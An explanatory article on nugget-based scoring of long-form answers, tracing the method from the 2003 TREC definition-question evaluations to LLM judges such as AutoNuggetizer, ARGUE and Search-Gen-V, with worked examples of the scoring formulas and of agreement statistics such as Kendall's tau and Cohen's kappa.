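# Nugget-based scoring of long-form answers by language-model judges

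## Grading a long answer fact by fact

Nugget-based scoring grades long written answers by the facts they contain. A grader first lists the facts a good answer should include, each as a short statement called a nugget, and then checks the answer for each one. The score is roughly the share of nuggets the answer covers. When the method began in 2003, people did all the work by hand. A large language model can now do the checking, and often writes the list as well, so a research group can grade far more answers than its members could read. It is less clear whether, and for what purposes, those grades can be trusted.

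Much of the current work concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls RAG the dominant way to ground a model's output in evidence and nugget-based evaluation the standard for long responses. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, for example, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) studied answers of up to 400 words to questions from Bing's search logs, such as how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade.

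The grader is often an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade text written by people or other models. A judge can give an overall mark, pick the better of two answers, or rule on one small item at a time, as in nugget scoring.

Short factual questions are easy to grade because the right answer is a name or a number, but long answers can word the same fact in many ways. *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) gives the example of a grader who expects to read that Al Sharpton is a "Harlem civil rights leader" and finds "New York civil rights activist". Most people would probably accept that, perhaps after some hesitation over "Harlem". In another of the paper's examples, most of the words match but the fact is different. The expected fact is that capsaicin relieves the pain of shingles, and the text says that an epilepsy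 drug does.

A question also does not always have one correct list of contents. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, give the example of asking which traditional dishes use a given ingredient. Two answers can name different dishes and be equally good, but both would lose marks under a list that required every dish. They keep the list but allow items that an answer satisfies by naming, for example, any two of seven dishes. They add a separate check where the order of events matters, since a history can get each milestone right but put them in the wrong order.

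Giving a whole answer a single mark out of ten is quick, but the mark doesn't show the reasons behind it. If one reader gives a six and another an eight, nobody can tell from the numbers whether they disagreed about a missing fact, a false one or the prose.

### The TREC method of 2003

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran into this trouble when it tried to grade answers to definition questions, such as "Who is Colin Powell?" or "What is mold?". NIST organises TREC, a long-running series of evaluations in which research groups run their systems on the same questions and NIST's assessors grade the results. Before adding definition questions to TREC, NIST held a pilot with 25 questions and eight runs, each consisting of one system's answers to all the questions. Voorhees reported the outcome in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003).

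Two assessors graded every response, first giving overall marks from 0 to 10 for content and for organisation. The marks from the assessors who had written the questions ranked the runs, labelled A to H, in the order FADEBGCH. The second assessors' marks ranked them FAEGDBHC. Most of the difference came from the organisation mark, which people interpreted differently. The assessors then graded the same responses again by listing facts and checking for them, and the two orders became FADGEBCH and FAGDEBCH.

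Kendall's tau puts a number on how close two such rankings are. Take every pair of runs, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Eight runs make 28 pairs. The overall marks conflict on four of these (D and E, D and G, B and G, C and H), and the nugget scores on one (D and G):

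- Overall marks: tau = (24 − 4) / 28 = 0.71
- Nugget scores: tau = (27 − 1) / 28 = 0.93

Lin and Demner-Fushman say that a tau above 0.8 is usually considered good and that researchers generally aim for 0.9. The improvement is encouraging, but it is based on only eight runs, and the second round also dropped the organisation mark, which had caused most of the trouble. Tau also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so swapping D and G, which had nearly identical scores from both sets of assessors, counts as much as swapping the best run and the worst.

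According to NIST's *Overview* of the TREC 2003 question-answering track, NIST adopted the two-step nugget procedure that year. The main task combined definition questions with short factual questions and requests for lists.

NIST first pooled the text that all the systems had returned, removed any sign of which system had produced what, and showed the pool to an assessor. The assessor used this pool and earlier research on the question to write the list of nuggets. Each nugget had to be a fact that the assessor could judge as either present in a response or absent from it. The assessor then marked each nugget as "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it was welcome but not necessary.

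In the second step, the assessor read each response and marked which nuggets appeared in it. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, which used the same method, specifies that assessors match nuggets by meaning rather than wording and count each nugget only once, even if the response repeats it.

The list for "What is the Cassini space probe?" had sixteen nuggets, eight of them vital. The seven-year journey and the Titan 4-B rocket were labeled vital, while NASA's responsibility for the orbiter and the controversy over launching plutonium were labeled okay. In *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005) disagreed with many of these labels and could not find a workable rule behind them.

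The score combined two quantities. Let r be the number of vital nuggets in the response, a the number of okay nuggets in it, R the number of vital nuggets on the list, and l the length of the response in characters, not counting spaces. Then:

- recall = r / R
- allowance = 100 × (r + a)
- precision = 1 if l is below the allowance, and otherwise 1 − (l − allowance) / l
- F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

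Recall alone is not enough, because a system could return the entire document collection and score perfectly. True precision would be the share of a response's facts that are on the list, but measuring it requires counting every fact in the response, which assessors found unworkable. Voorhees gives the example of a fragment about an actor who "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", which could be counted as two facts or five. The metric therefore uses length as a substitute for precision. Each nugget found adds 100 characters to the response's allowance, and text beyond the allowance lowers the score. Okay nuggets don't count toward recall, but they do extend the allowance, so a system can include them with little or no loss of score.

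The number β sets how much more recall counts than precision. NIST used 5 in 2003, an arbitrary choice that later seemed to favor recall too much, and 3 in 2004. In one response about the actor Christopher Reeve, the assessor found two of three vital nuggets and one okay nugget, so recall was 0.67 and the allowance was 300 characters. If the response fits within the allowance, it scores 0.68 with β at 5 and 0.69 with β at 3. Padding it with junk to 600 characters cuts precision to 0.5 but lowers the score only slightly, to 0.66 and 0.65 respectively.

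The choice of which nuggets to label vital affected the results more. Lin and Demner-Fushman randomly shuffled the vital and okay labels in the 2004 data a thousand times, without changing the assessors' matches. One run came first in 511 of the trials and another in 463, so which system ranked first depended on labels that were assigned without a firm rule.

The Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004 for grading summaries, replaces the two-way split with a count. Several people each summarize the same documents, and annotators identify the units of content in those summaries, matching units that differ only in wording. Each unit's weight is the number of human summaries it appears in. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible with that many units. If its units weigh 4, 2 and 1, and the three heaviest units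 available weigh 4, 4 and 3, it scores 7/11, or 0.64. Because the weights come from what several writers chose to include, no single assessor has to decide what is essential, but every set of documents needs several human summaries.

### Programs that counted shared words

An assessor writes a nugget list once but has to read every new response. Developers who wanted to know whether a change had improved their system had to wait for the next yearly TREC or grade the output themselves.

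Pourpre, a program Lin and Demner-Fushman introduced in 2005, replaced the assessor's reading with word counts. For each nugget, it finds the passage of the response that shares the most words with it and awards the fraction of the nugget's words that appear there. If a nugget has four words and that passage contains three of them, the match is worth 3/4. Pourpre doesn't combine matches from different passages. These fractions replace the assessor's yes-or-no decisions in the TREC formula.

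This crude procedure ranked systems surprisingly well. On the 2003 data, its best version reached a tau of 0.88 with the official ranking. Pourpre reversed 81 of the 1,431 pairs of runs, and the official scores in those pairs never differed by more than 0.061. NIST estimated that two runs had to differ by about 0.1 for 95% confidence that one was better, so every reversal was within the noise of the human grading.

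Agreement fell to 0.83 on the 2004 data and 0.71 on the 2005 data. In 2005, the run that human assessors scored highest did poorly under Pourpre. A trained librarian had written it, summarising the documents in new words, while the automatic systems mostly copied sentences from them. Any grader that depends on shared vocabulary will fail on good paraphrase, which language models now routinely produce.

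In another experiment, Lin and Demner-Fushman replaced Pourpre's word matching with that of ROUGE, an established program for scoring summaries, and kept the TREC formula. Agreement with the official rankings, measured by tau, hardly changed. They concluded that most of Pourpre's advantage over plain ROUGE came from the formula's separate nuggets, vital labels and length allowance, and little from how it matched each nugget. A grader can therefore rank systems well enough to get a high tau even when its decisions on individual facts are unreliable, because many of the errors cancel out over dozens of questions.

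*Nuggeteer* (Marton and Radul, 2006) gives a yes or no for each nugget as well as an overall score. Each decision depends on whether the overlap in words and short phrases passes a threshold, but if an assessor has already judged identical text, the program reuses that verdict. Its tau was 0.90 for 2004 and 0.86 for 2005, well above Pourpre's. Marton and Radul had picked the threshold on the same data, which inflated these results somewhat. With a method less prone to this, their result for 2003 dropped from 0.88 to 0.84.

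Marton and Radul also tried comparing new responses with old ones that assessors had credited with a nugget, but word overlap could produce false matches. One nugget was that the composer Aaron Copland was born in Brooklyn in 1900. An earlier response had quoted a newspaper sentence that mentioned Copland's "American-sounding" music and, later, a "Brooklyn-born" composer. A new response quoted the same sentence but stopped before "Brooklyn", and the program still credited it with the nugget. They also warned of the opposite error, that approximate grading tends to undervalue new results because they may share no keywords with the nugget list.

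With language models, scoring no longer depends on shared words. For the 2024 evaluation, Pradeep and colleagues redesigned the two TREC steps so that a model could write the nuggets, assign them, or do both. Assigning a nugget means labeling it as fully, partly or not supported by the answer. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports a strict score of 0.50 on vital nuggets for the best runs. People corrected the nugget lists for that evaluation, and a model assigned the labels.

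### Expected facts and stated facts

A nugget score measures recall, the share of the facts an answer should include that it does include. Precision is the share of the facts the answer states that are correct.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known precision measure for long text. Min and colleagues split model-written biographies into statements of one fact each and had people check every statement against Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of statements that Wikipedia supports. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%, and the search-based PerplexityAI scored 72%. Min and colleagues labeled each statement as either supported or not, and avoided a label for partial support because its definition "may be subjective and can lead to low agreement". The same objection applies to the three-way labels now common in nugget scoring. They also noted that FActScore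 does not measure recall. A model can raise its score by writing less or by declining to answer about obscure people.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. The question is "Why are flamingos pink?", and the list has four nuggets: the colour comes from carotenoid pigments; the birds get them from algae and brine shrimp; chicks hatch grey; zoo flamingos fade if their feed lacks the pigments.

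Answer A reads: "Flamingos are pink because of carotenoid pigments. They are wading birds. They often stand on one leg."

Answer B reads: "The pink comes from carotenoid pigments. Flamingos get these from algae and brine shrimp. Chicks hatch grey. Zoo flamingos fade if their feed lacks the pigments. Flamingos live only in Africa. They lay blue eggs. They turn pink within a week of hatching. They cannot fly."

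| | Expected facts present | Recall | Stated facts correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Answer B | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |

Nugget recall gives B full marks because none of its four false sentences is about an item on the list. The old length allowance would not have caught them either, because B is well under 400 characters. Pradeep and colleagues state that their evaluation covers only recall and leaves citation support and fluency to other methods. Chen and colleagues partly address the problem by deducting marks when an answer contradicts an item on the list, but an answer still loses no marks for a false statement about something the list doesn't mention.

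Real models show the same divergence, though less sharply. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) measured precision and recall for six small or older models on three sets of prompts. They conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. That holds for every model on two of the sets, but on LongFact, whose prompts span 38 topics, three of the six had higher recall. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for each fact on the reference list, and had the highest recall of the six (44%) and the lowest precision (29%). GPT-4o mini had nearly the same recall (43%) with fewer claims, about five per reference fact, and had the highest precision (39%).

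### Agreement on single labels

Tau compares rankings of systems. Cohen's kappa and macro F1 are the usual measures of whether two graders agree about individual nuggets.

Suppose a person and an LLM judge each label the same 100 nuggets as present in an answer or absent from it. Each calls 50 present and 50 absent, and their labels match on 40 of each kind, so raw agreement is 80%. But two graders who labelled at random in those proportions would already match half the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). Kappa takes that part out:

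- kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

Now suppose the answers are nearly complete. Each grader calls 90 nuggets present and 10 absent, but they never pick the same ten. They still match on 80 nuggets, all of them "present", so raw agreement is 80% again. Chance agreement, however, has risen to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82:

- kappa = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11

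The two graders agree slightly less often than they would with random labelling. When one label is rare, both graders can use the common one almost everywhere and match most of the time without agreeing on any hard case. This matters for nuggets because the grading is often meant to find missing facts.

Macro F1 exposes the problem in another way. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one label. With two graders it equals twice the number of matches on that label divided by the number of times the two of them used it, so it doesn't matter which grader counts as the reference. Macro F1 is the plain average over the labels, and a rare label therefore weighs as much as a common one:

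- Balanced case: present 80/100 = 0.80, absent 80/100 = 0.80, macro F1 = 0.80
- Rare-label case: present 160/180 = 0.89, absent 0/20 = 0, macro F1 = 0.44

Both measures can handle three labels by adding a third product to chance agreement and a third F1 to the average. When a label is rare, a few judgments can change either measure sharply. If the graders in the second case had agreed on five of the ten nuggets each had marked absent, raw agreement would have risen from 80% to 90%, and kappa from −0.11 to 0.44. A low kappa on lopsided data may therefore come from careless grading or from a few difficult nuggets, and comparing kappas between studies with different label proportions is risky.

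## How a model labels each fact and how the labels become a score

Kappa and macro F1 compare labels assigned by people or models. At TREC, many of those labels now come from AutoNuggetizer, which Pradeep and colleagues built for their 2024 redesign of the method. Its fully automatic version, which ran on GPT-4o, let the organisers score all 146 submitted runs on all 301 topics.

### From passages to labels

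For each question, AutoNuggetizer works in five steps:

1. It takes the passages that a grader has marked as at least "related" to the question. The grader is either a NIST assessor or UMBRELA, a program that has a language model judge relevance.
2. GPT-4o reads the passages ten at a time and keeps a running list of nuggets, which starts out empty. After each batch it returns an updated list of at most 30 nuggets, each 1 to 12 words long, with the most important first.
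3. GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay, up to ten per call.
4. The program sorts the nuggets by importance and keeps the first 20. This usually cuts a few okay nuggets and occasionally a vital one.
5. GPT-4o receives the question, one system's answer and up to ten nuggets, and returns a label for each: support if the answer captures the whole nugget, partial support if it captures part, and no support if it captures none of it.

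The running list keeps computation low, but once it holds 30 nuggets, the model can add a new fact only by removing an old one, and by then it no longer has the passage the old one came from. Pradeep and colleagues also tell the model to prefer nuggets with "more interesting information", which isn't necessarily the information a reader needs.

They also forbid redundancy, without much success. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, print an automatic list with eleven vital nuggets for the question about African rulers and the triangle trade. One nugget is that the rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade, another that their cooperation enabled it on a large scale, and a third that their complicity was essential for its scale. An answer could gain or lose three of the eleven vital marks on this one point. The list that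 NIST assessors corrected has only one of the three.

In the last step, the model matches nuggets by meaning, as the TREC assessors do, so it has to draw inferences. Its instructions for this are about one sentence per label. It has to return the labels without an explanation, so nobody can look up the reasoning behind a label that seems wrong.

For 2025, the TREC organisers replaced one-line searches with narratives, which are requests of two or three sentences covering several topics. The main example in the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* covers athletes' pay, inclusion, cultural influence, the business of sport, equipment, training and mindset. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 Thinking 32B and GPT-OSS 120B) now propose nuggets independently. GPT-4.1 merges the proposals, removes duplicates and later assigns the nuggets to the answers,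 so the wider choice of models affects only the first draft of the list.

The organisers also split each narrative into up to ten sub-narratives, which are narrower topics such as "athlete compensation issues". Models draft the sub-narratives and people review them. GPT-4.1 or a NIST assessor then maps every nugget to a sub-narrative, adding a new sub-narrative if none fits. An answer covers a sub-narrative if it fully supports at least one of the nuggets under it.

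In the published example, an answer fully supported the nugget that athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial, so it covered the topic of pay. It did not cover the business topic, because it only partly supported one of that topic's two nuggets and did not support the other. Under this rule, partial support earns no credit, and one full match covers a topic even if the answer misses every other nugget in it.

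### Questions with accepted answers

A nugget can also be a question. In *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, Mayfield, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed ARGUE, a framework for grading reports that cite their sources. They objected that, with nuggets in their usual form, a false statement counts the same as one that matches no nugget, and citations don't affect the score.

In ARGUE, a nugget consists of a question and the answers a grader should accept, and each answer comes with the documents that contain it. The grader goes through the report sentence by sentence, using a flowchart of eight yes-or-no questions, and rewards, penalises or ignores each sentence:

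- A sentence earns a reward if it answers a nugget question and cites a document that contains the answer.
- It earns a penalty if the cited document doesn't support it, or if it needs a citation and has none. For a missing citation, the penalty applies only the first time the report makes the claim.
- It has no effect if it needs no citation, as with an introduction, or if its citation is sound but it answers no nugget question.
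- A sentence stating that the documents lack some piece of information earns a reward if the assessor listed that gap as a nugget, and otherwise can earn a penalty.

Recall is the share of nuggets that the report answers with a suitable citation. Precision is the share of counted sentences that are rewarded.

Mayfield and colleagues give the example of a report for a Hollywood journalist on how *Avengers: Endgame* and *Avatar* competed to be the highest-grossing film. There are five nugget questions, and the report has 16 sentences. Five sentences answer a nugget question, but three of them answer the same one, about *Avatar*'s re-release in China. The report therefore answers three of the five questions, and recall is 3/5, or 0.60. The calculation excludes the other eleven sentences, so precision is 5/5, or 1.00.

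Auto-ARGUE is a version in which a language model makes these judgments. In *Insider Knowledge* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B checked each sentence of a report for a correct answer to each nugget question, using human-written nuggets. According to *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), Auto-ARGUE's ranking of systems correlated well with the human ranking in an earlier multilingual TREC task. The question format is also easy to adopt. In *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), a model wrote a question for each existing statement, with the statement as the answer.

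Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) used both versions in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*. NIST assessors graded reports of up to 2,000 characters, and Auto-ARGUE graded reports of up to 10,000. A model filled in some citation judgments that were missing from the NIST assessments. A nugget counted only if the citations also fully supported the sentence that stated it. They gave no credit for partial citation support, because nobody could tell which part of the sentence lacked support. Partial support for a nugget has the same problem, since the label doesn't record which part of the fact is missing.

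Checking one sentence at a time shows where a fact appears, but it is awkward when a fact takes two sentences to state. Mayfield and colleagues acknowledge this and think the framework can be extended by combining several pieces of evidence, but they don't work out how.

### Grades without an answer key

Farzi and Dietz (2024), in *Pencils Down! Automatic Rubric-based Evaluation of Retrieve/Generate Systems*, keep the questions but drop the accepted answers. In their RUBRIC method, a model drafts about ten questions for a query, and people can revise them. A second model then grades how well each passage of a response answers each question, from 0 to 5. A 5 means the answer is highly relevant, complete and accurate, a 4 allows minor gaps or inaccuracies, and a 3 allows noticeable ones.

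For the query "When did rock'n'roll begin?", one of the questions was which musicians count as pioneers, and a passage naming Elvis Presley received a 5. This format suits questions with many good answers because nobody has to list them all in advance. But without a list to compare answers with, the grading model has to judge accuracy from what it learned in training. Farzi and Dietz have the model copy out the answer it found so that people can check it.

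Farzi and Dietz checked 200 grades for this query by hand and found that most were either 0 or 4 and only 24 were 5, so the six-grade scale is less fine in practice than it looks. They take a passage's best grade on any question as its overall grade, and count the passage as relevant if that grade reaches a threshold. A passage that answers one question well can therefore score as high as one that answers all ten. This method is reasonable for judging search results, which were the main test, but it doesn't measure whether a long answer is complete.

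Farzi and Dietz also tried key facts in place of questions. On queries from school textbooks, tau with the official ranking fell from 0.90 to 0.75. The difference was smaller on one set of web searches and negligible on another. They suspect that models handle questions better because the models' training data include many question-answering datasets and few collections of nuggets, but they didn't test this.

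### Written rules for partial support

AutoNuggetizer's prompt barely defines the middle label. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) give much more detailed rules in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*. Their Search-Gen-V is a small, 4-billion-parameter model that labels nuggets. They built it to supply rewards for training other models, which requires producing a great many labels with little compute, but they had not yet used it for this.

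The model checks each nugget against the text in a fixed order:

1. If the text explicitly states the opposite, the label is no support.
2. If the text states every essential fact explicitly and unambiguously, the label is support. Essential facts include the subject, the action, key quantities, dates, conditions and qualifiers. Words such as "always", "some" and "may" have to match exactly.
3. If the text supports at least one essential fact but another is missing, hedged or ambiguous, the label is partial support. The same label applies if the match needs a small, safe inference.
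4. In all other cases, the label is no support.

Ma and colleagues consider it safe, for example, to infer a nugget that mentions revenue of $10 million from a text that mentions a "turnover of $10 million". They consider it unsafe to infer a nugget saying that the company is doing well from a text in which the chief executive has bought a new car.

Search-Gen-V divides a long answer into paragraphs, labels every nugget against each paragraph and keeps each nugget's best label. If the first paragraph contains half of a fact and the third contains the other half, each paragraph gets a partial-support label, and so does the whole answer, even though it contains the complete fact. Pourpre had the same limitation twenty years earlier. The rule can also make the score too high, because a fact stated in one paragraph keeps its support label even if a later paragraph denies it.

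Ma and colleagues trained the model to reproduce the labels of a larger one, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a validation set of TREC questions, its macro F1 against Gemini's labels for single paragraphs was 0.70, compared with 0.57 for an untrained model of the same size. These figures measure agreement with Gemini, whose labels can be wrong. Where Gemini's labels differed from those of another large model, Qwen3-235B, human experts preferred Gemini's 281 times and Qwen's 225 times, with 31 ties.

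A careful procedure also can't fix a bad nugget. In Ma and colleagues' list for "Why are people boycotting Starbucks?", one vital nugget is that conservative Christians called for a boycott "last winter". A judge can't determine which winter that was without the original article.

### Hard cases

The table compares how three sets of written instructions handle five common difficulties. "Open" means the grader has to decide without a rule.

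| Case | AutoNuggetizer | Search-Gen-V | ARGUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a compound fact | Partial support | Partial support | Depends on the accepted answers |
| Hedged claim | Open | Partial support | Open |
| Wrong number or date | Open | Open | Wrong, unless on the list |
| Implied fact | Open | Partial support if the inference is safe, otherwise no support | Open |
| Contradiction | Open | No support | Wrong answer |

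The score for a compound fact depends on whether it is written as one nugget or several. One automatic nugget was that African rulers sold war captives, criminals and debtors. The corrected list has a separate nugget for each group. An answer that mentions only war captives gets partial support on the automatic list, which scores 0 under strict scoring and 0.5 under half-credit scoring. On the corrected list, it gets one support label out of three under either method. Splitting the nugget removes the need for a partial support label here, but it also gives the topic three places on the list instead of one.

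In ARGUE, whoever writes the accepted answers decides how much detail a report must give. In the film example, one question is what studio executives did to *Avengers: Endgame* to raise its earnings. Both "Added six minutes of additional footage" and "Added footage" are accepted answers, so a report gets full credit without giving the length.

An answer can hedge more or less than the nugget does. Suppose a nugget says that coffee lowers the risk of diabetes. Under Ma and colleagues' rules, an answer that says coffee "may" lower the risk gets partial support. If the nugget contains "may" and the answer leaves it out, the overconfident answer should also get partial support, because the qualifiers still don't match. AutoNuggetizer's instructions don't mention hedges, and a lenient judge could reasonably give both answers full support.

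Dates and other numbers can be hard to label consistently. Mayfield and colleagues use the example of a question whose accepted answer is "June". If the event took place on 26 June, the list of accepted answers should also include that date, so that a grader can tell the correct date from a wrong one such as 12 June. Under Search-Gen-V's rules, if the nugget gives the date as 26 June, an answer of "June" lacks an essential detail and gets partial support. An answer of "12 June" doesn't clearly fit any rule. It is not quite the opposite of the nugget, and the rule for partial support covers missing, hedged or ambiguous details, but not wrong ones. One judge could call it a contradiction and another could give half credit because the month is right. The rules also set no tolerance for rounding, so a judge has to decide whether "about 600,000" matches 612,000.

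Implied facts reveal a disagreement about what the labels are for. Ma and colleagues count clear paraphrases as safe inferences, so if a text says that someone "reached the summit", a nugget saying that they "climbed the mountain" is labelled only partially supported. A judge who follows the TREC practice of matching by meaning would label it fully supported. Ma and colleagues also have a version of the prompt without the partial-support label, for questions with short answers. Read literally, it requires the judge to label the paraphrase unsupported, which is surely too harsh.

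In the example about African rulers, the answer says that the rulers received "gold, guns, and other goods from Europe". GPT-4o labeled the nugget that they exchanged slaves for firearms as partially supported. A NIST assessor labeled an almost identical nugget on the corrected list as fully supported, and the assessor seems right, since guns are firearms.

The other case involves a nugget worded identically in both lists, that African rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. The answer describes them transporting captives to the coast and selling them there but doesn't mention forts. GPT-4o chose support and the assessor chose no support, although partial support was the obvious label under the written definitions.

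Contradictions are a problem for scoring as well as labeling. Ma and colleagues have a clear rule for labeling them, but a contradiction then earns zero, the same as leaving the fact out. A reader would rather have no date than a false one, and the score doesn't reflect that preference. ARGUE separates wrongly answered questions from unanswered ones, and Mayfield and colleagues suggest that a metric could use the difference, though their own recall formula doesn't.

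### From labels to a score

To score an answer, give each nugget a value: 1 for support, 0 for no support, and either 0 (strict) or 0.5 (half-credit) for partial support. With V as the number of vital nuggets and K as the number of okay nuggets, there are three ways to combine the values:

- all-nugget score = sum of all values / (V + K)
- vital score = sum of the vital values / V
- weighted score = (sum of the vital values + 0.5 × sum of the okay values) / (V + 0.5 × K)

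Each of the three measures can be strict or half-credit, which makes six scores. A run's score is the average over its topics. TREC's main measure is the strict vital score, which excludes okay nuggets and gives no credit for partial support.

Pradeep and colleagues print five nuggets from the automatic list on African rulers, with GPT-4o's labels for one answer:

| Nugget | Importance | Label | Strict value | Half-credit value |
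|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Support | 1 | 1 |
| Rulers waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No support | 0 | 0 |
| Rulers exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partial support | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rulers' involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | Vital | Support | 1 | 1 |
| Rulers' trade led to increased internal slavery | Okay | Partial support | 0 | 0.5 |

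The scores for these five are:

- vital strict = 2 / 4 = 0.50
- vital half-credit = 2.5 / 4 = 0.625
- all strict = 2 / 5 = 0.40
- all half-credit = 3 / 5 = 0.60
- weighted strict = 2 / 4.5 = 0.44
- weighted half-credit = (2.5 + 0.25) / 4.5 = 0.61

If GPT-4o had treated guns as firearms, the vital strict score would have risen from 0.50 to 0.75, and the vital half-credit score from 0.625 to 0.75. Under strict scoring, a nugget gains a full point when its label changes from partial support to support, and nothing when it changes from no support to partial support. Under half-credit scoring, it gains half a point from each change. The better choice therefore depends partly on which of these two distinctions a judge makes more consistently.

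The five nuggets are a sample from the full list in the 2024 results, which has nine vital nuggets and six okay ones. GPT-4o labeled four of the vital nuggets as support, three as partial and two as no support. It labeled two of the okay nuggets as support and four as partial. The vital strict score is therefore 4/9, or 0.44, and the all-nugget half-credit score is 9.5/15, or 0.63.

Some of the partial labels are hard to defend. Three of them are for okay nuggets about tension and violence, upheavals within Africa, and attacks on rival communities. The answer says that European weapons gave rulers military and political advantages over their rivals, but it doesn't mention any resulting violence, upheaval or attack. Changing those three labels to no support would lower the half-credit score from 0.63 to 0.53 and leave the strict scores unchanged.

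The same answer scores much lower on the corrected list. The assessor found only one of the list's six vital nuggets in the answer, for a vital strict score of 0.17, and gave no partial labels. Both the nuggets and the grader changed between the two results, so we can't attribute the gap to either alone. One answer also can't show how often such gaps occur. But a nugget score used to diagnose a single answer can move from 0.44 to 0.17 without any change to the answer.

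Some scoring systems add penalties. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe an open-source framework in which every criterion has a weight, and the weight can be negative. As long as there is at least one positive weight, the score is:

- score = sum of (weight × value) / sum of the positive weights, with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1

With a weight of 1 for vital nuggets, 0.5 for okay nuggets and half credit for partial support, the answer in the five-nugget example scores 2.75/4.5, or 0.61, as before. If the rubric also has a criterion with a weight of −1 for saying that Africans played no part in the trade, an otherwise identical answer that makes this claim scores (2.75 − 1)/4.5, or 0.39. Since the penalty isn't in the denominator, an answer that avoids the error can still reach 1. Scores can't fall below 0, so once the penalties have cancelled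 an answer's credit, further errors don't lower its score. If a rubric contains only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls by the share of the penalty weight that the answer triggers.

Autorubric also lets a judge answer "cannot assess". The user chooses whether to drop such a criterion from the calculation or keep it with a fixed value. Dropping it can raise the score. If the judge couldn't assess the firearms nugget and it was dropped, the same answer's vital strict score would be 2/3 instead of 2/4.

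### False additions and padding

A penalty applies only to errors that someone anticipated. Other false statements, such as the claim that flamingos live only in Africa, still don't lower an answer's score.

Padding doesn't lower the scores either. The answer about African rulers loses no points for repeating at the end, almost word for word, that rulers captured and supplied slaves to European traders. It also loses none for explaining that sugar, coffee and tobacco went back to Europe, which isn't on either list. The 2003 formula would have penalized text beyond the length allowance, but the 2024 scores have no length penalty, and TREC relies on its 400-word limit instead.

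A length limit prevents extreme padding, but systems can still gain by using all the space allowed. In the 2024 results, longer answers generally contained more of the vital nuggets. This is partly appropriate, since a longer answer has room for more facts. But answers of the same length also differed widely, so length left much of the variation unexplained. Pradeep and colleagues suggest comparing each system's score with the best score achieved at that length, which would give credit to a system that covers the same facts in half the words.

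ARGUE's precision doesn't solve the problem either. It penalises unsupported sentences but ignores irrelevant ones with sound citations, which is how the film report got a perfect 1.00 with only five useful sentences out of 16. Two of the measures in *Insider Knowledge* do register the excess:

- nugget density = nuggets covered / sentences = 3 / 16 = 0.19
- relevant sentences = sentences with a nugget / sentences = 5 / 16 = 0.31

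The relevant-sentences metric still gives credit for repeating a fact. The density metric doesn't, but a system could raise its density just by joining short sentences into long ones.

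## How far human graders agree with one another

The usual test of an LLM judge is to compare its labels with a person's. Agreement on 80% of nuggets could be poor or excellent, depending on how often two people would agree on the same nuggets. People can disagree about which facts belong on the list, which of them are vital, and whether an answer contains them. The TREC question-answering evaluations provide evidence on all three, though most of it concerns the vital labels.

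### Separate lists for the same question

In the 2003 pilot, two assessors each wrote their own nugget list for a question. Their rankings of the runs were almost identical, but their scores differed more. According to Voorhees, the second assessors gave every run a higher average score than the question authors did, by between 0.04 and 0.11. With a passing score of 0.65, one run would have passed on the question authors' grades and five on the second assessors'.

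The nugget lists weren't fully independent. The second assessors worked from the pooled responses and the author's one- or two-paragraph definition, which probably made their lists more alike.

Dang and Lin (2007), in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, explain that cost kept them from having several people write nugget lists for the much larger 2006 evaluation. Someone would also have had to match up the lists, which is hard when one person's nugget covers three of another's or implies one without stating it.

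### Votes on which facts are vital

It is much cheaper to keep one list and ask more people which items on it are vital. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, recruited nine people, a mix of graduate students and volunteers from the field, to relabel NIST's lists for 189 questions. They kept NIST's decisions about which responses contained which nuggets, so only the vital and okay labels changed. They then rescored every run with each person's labels and compared the ranking with the official one:

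| Year | Questions | Runs | Lowest tau | Average tau | Highest tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 50 | 54 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 2004 | 64 | 63 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 2005 | 75 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

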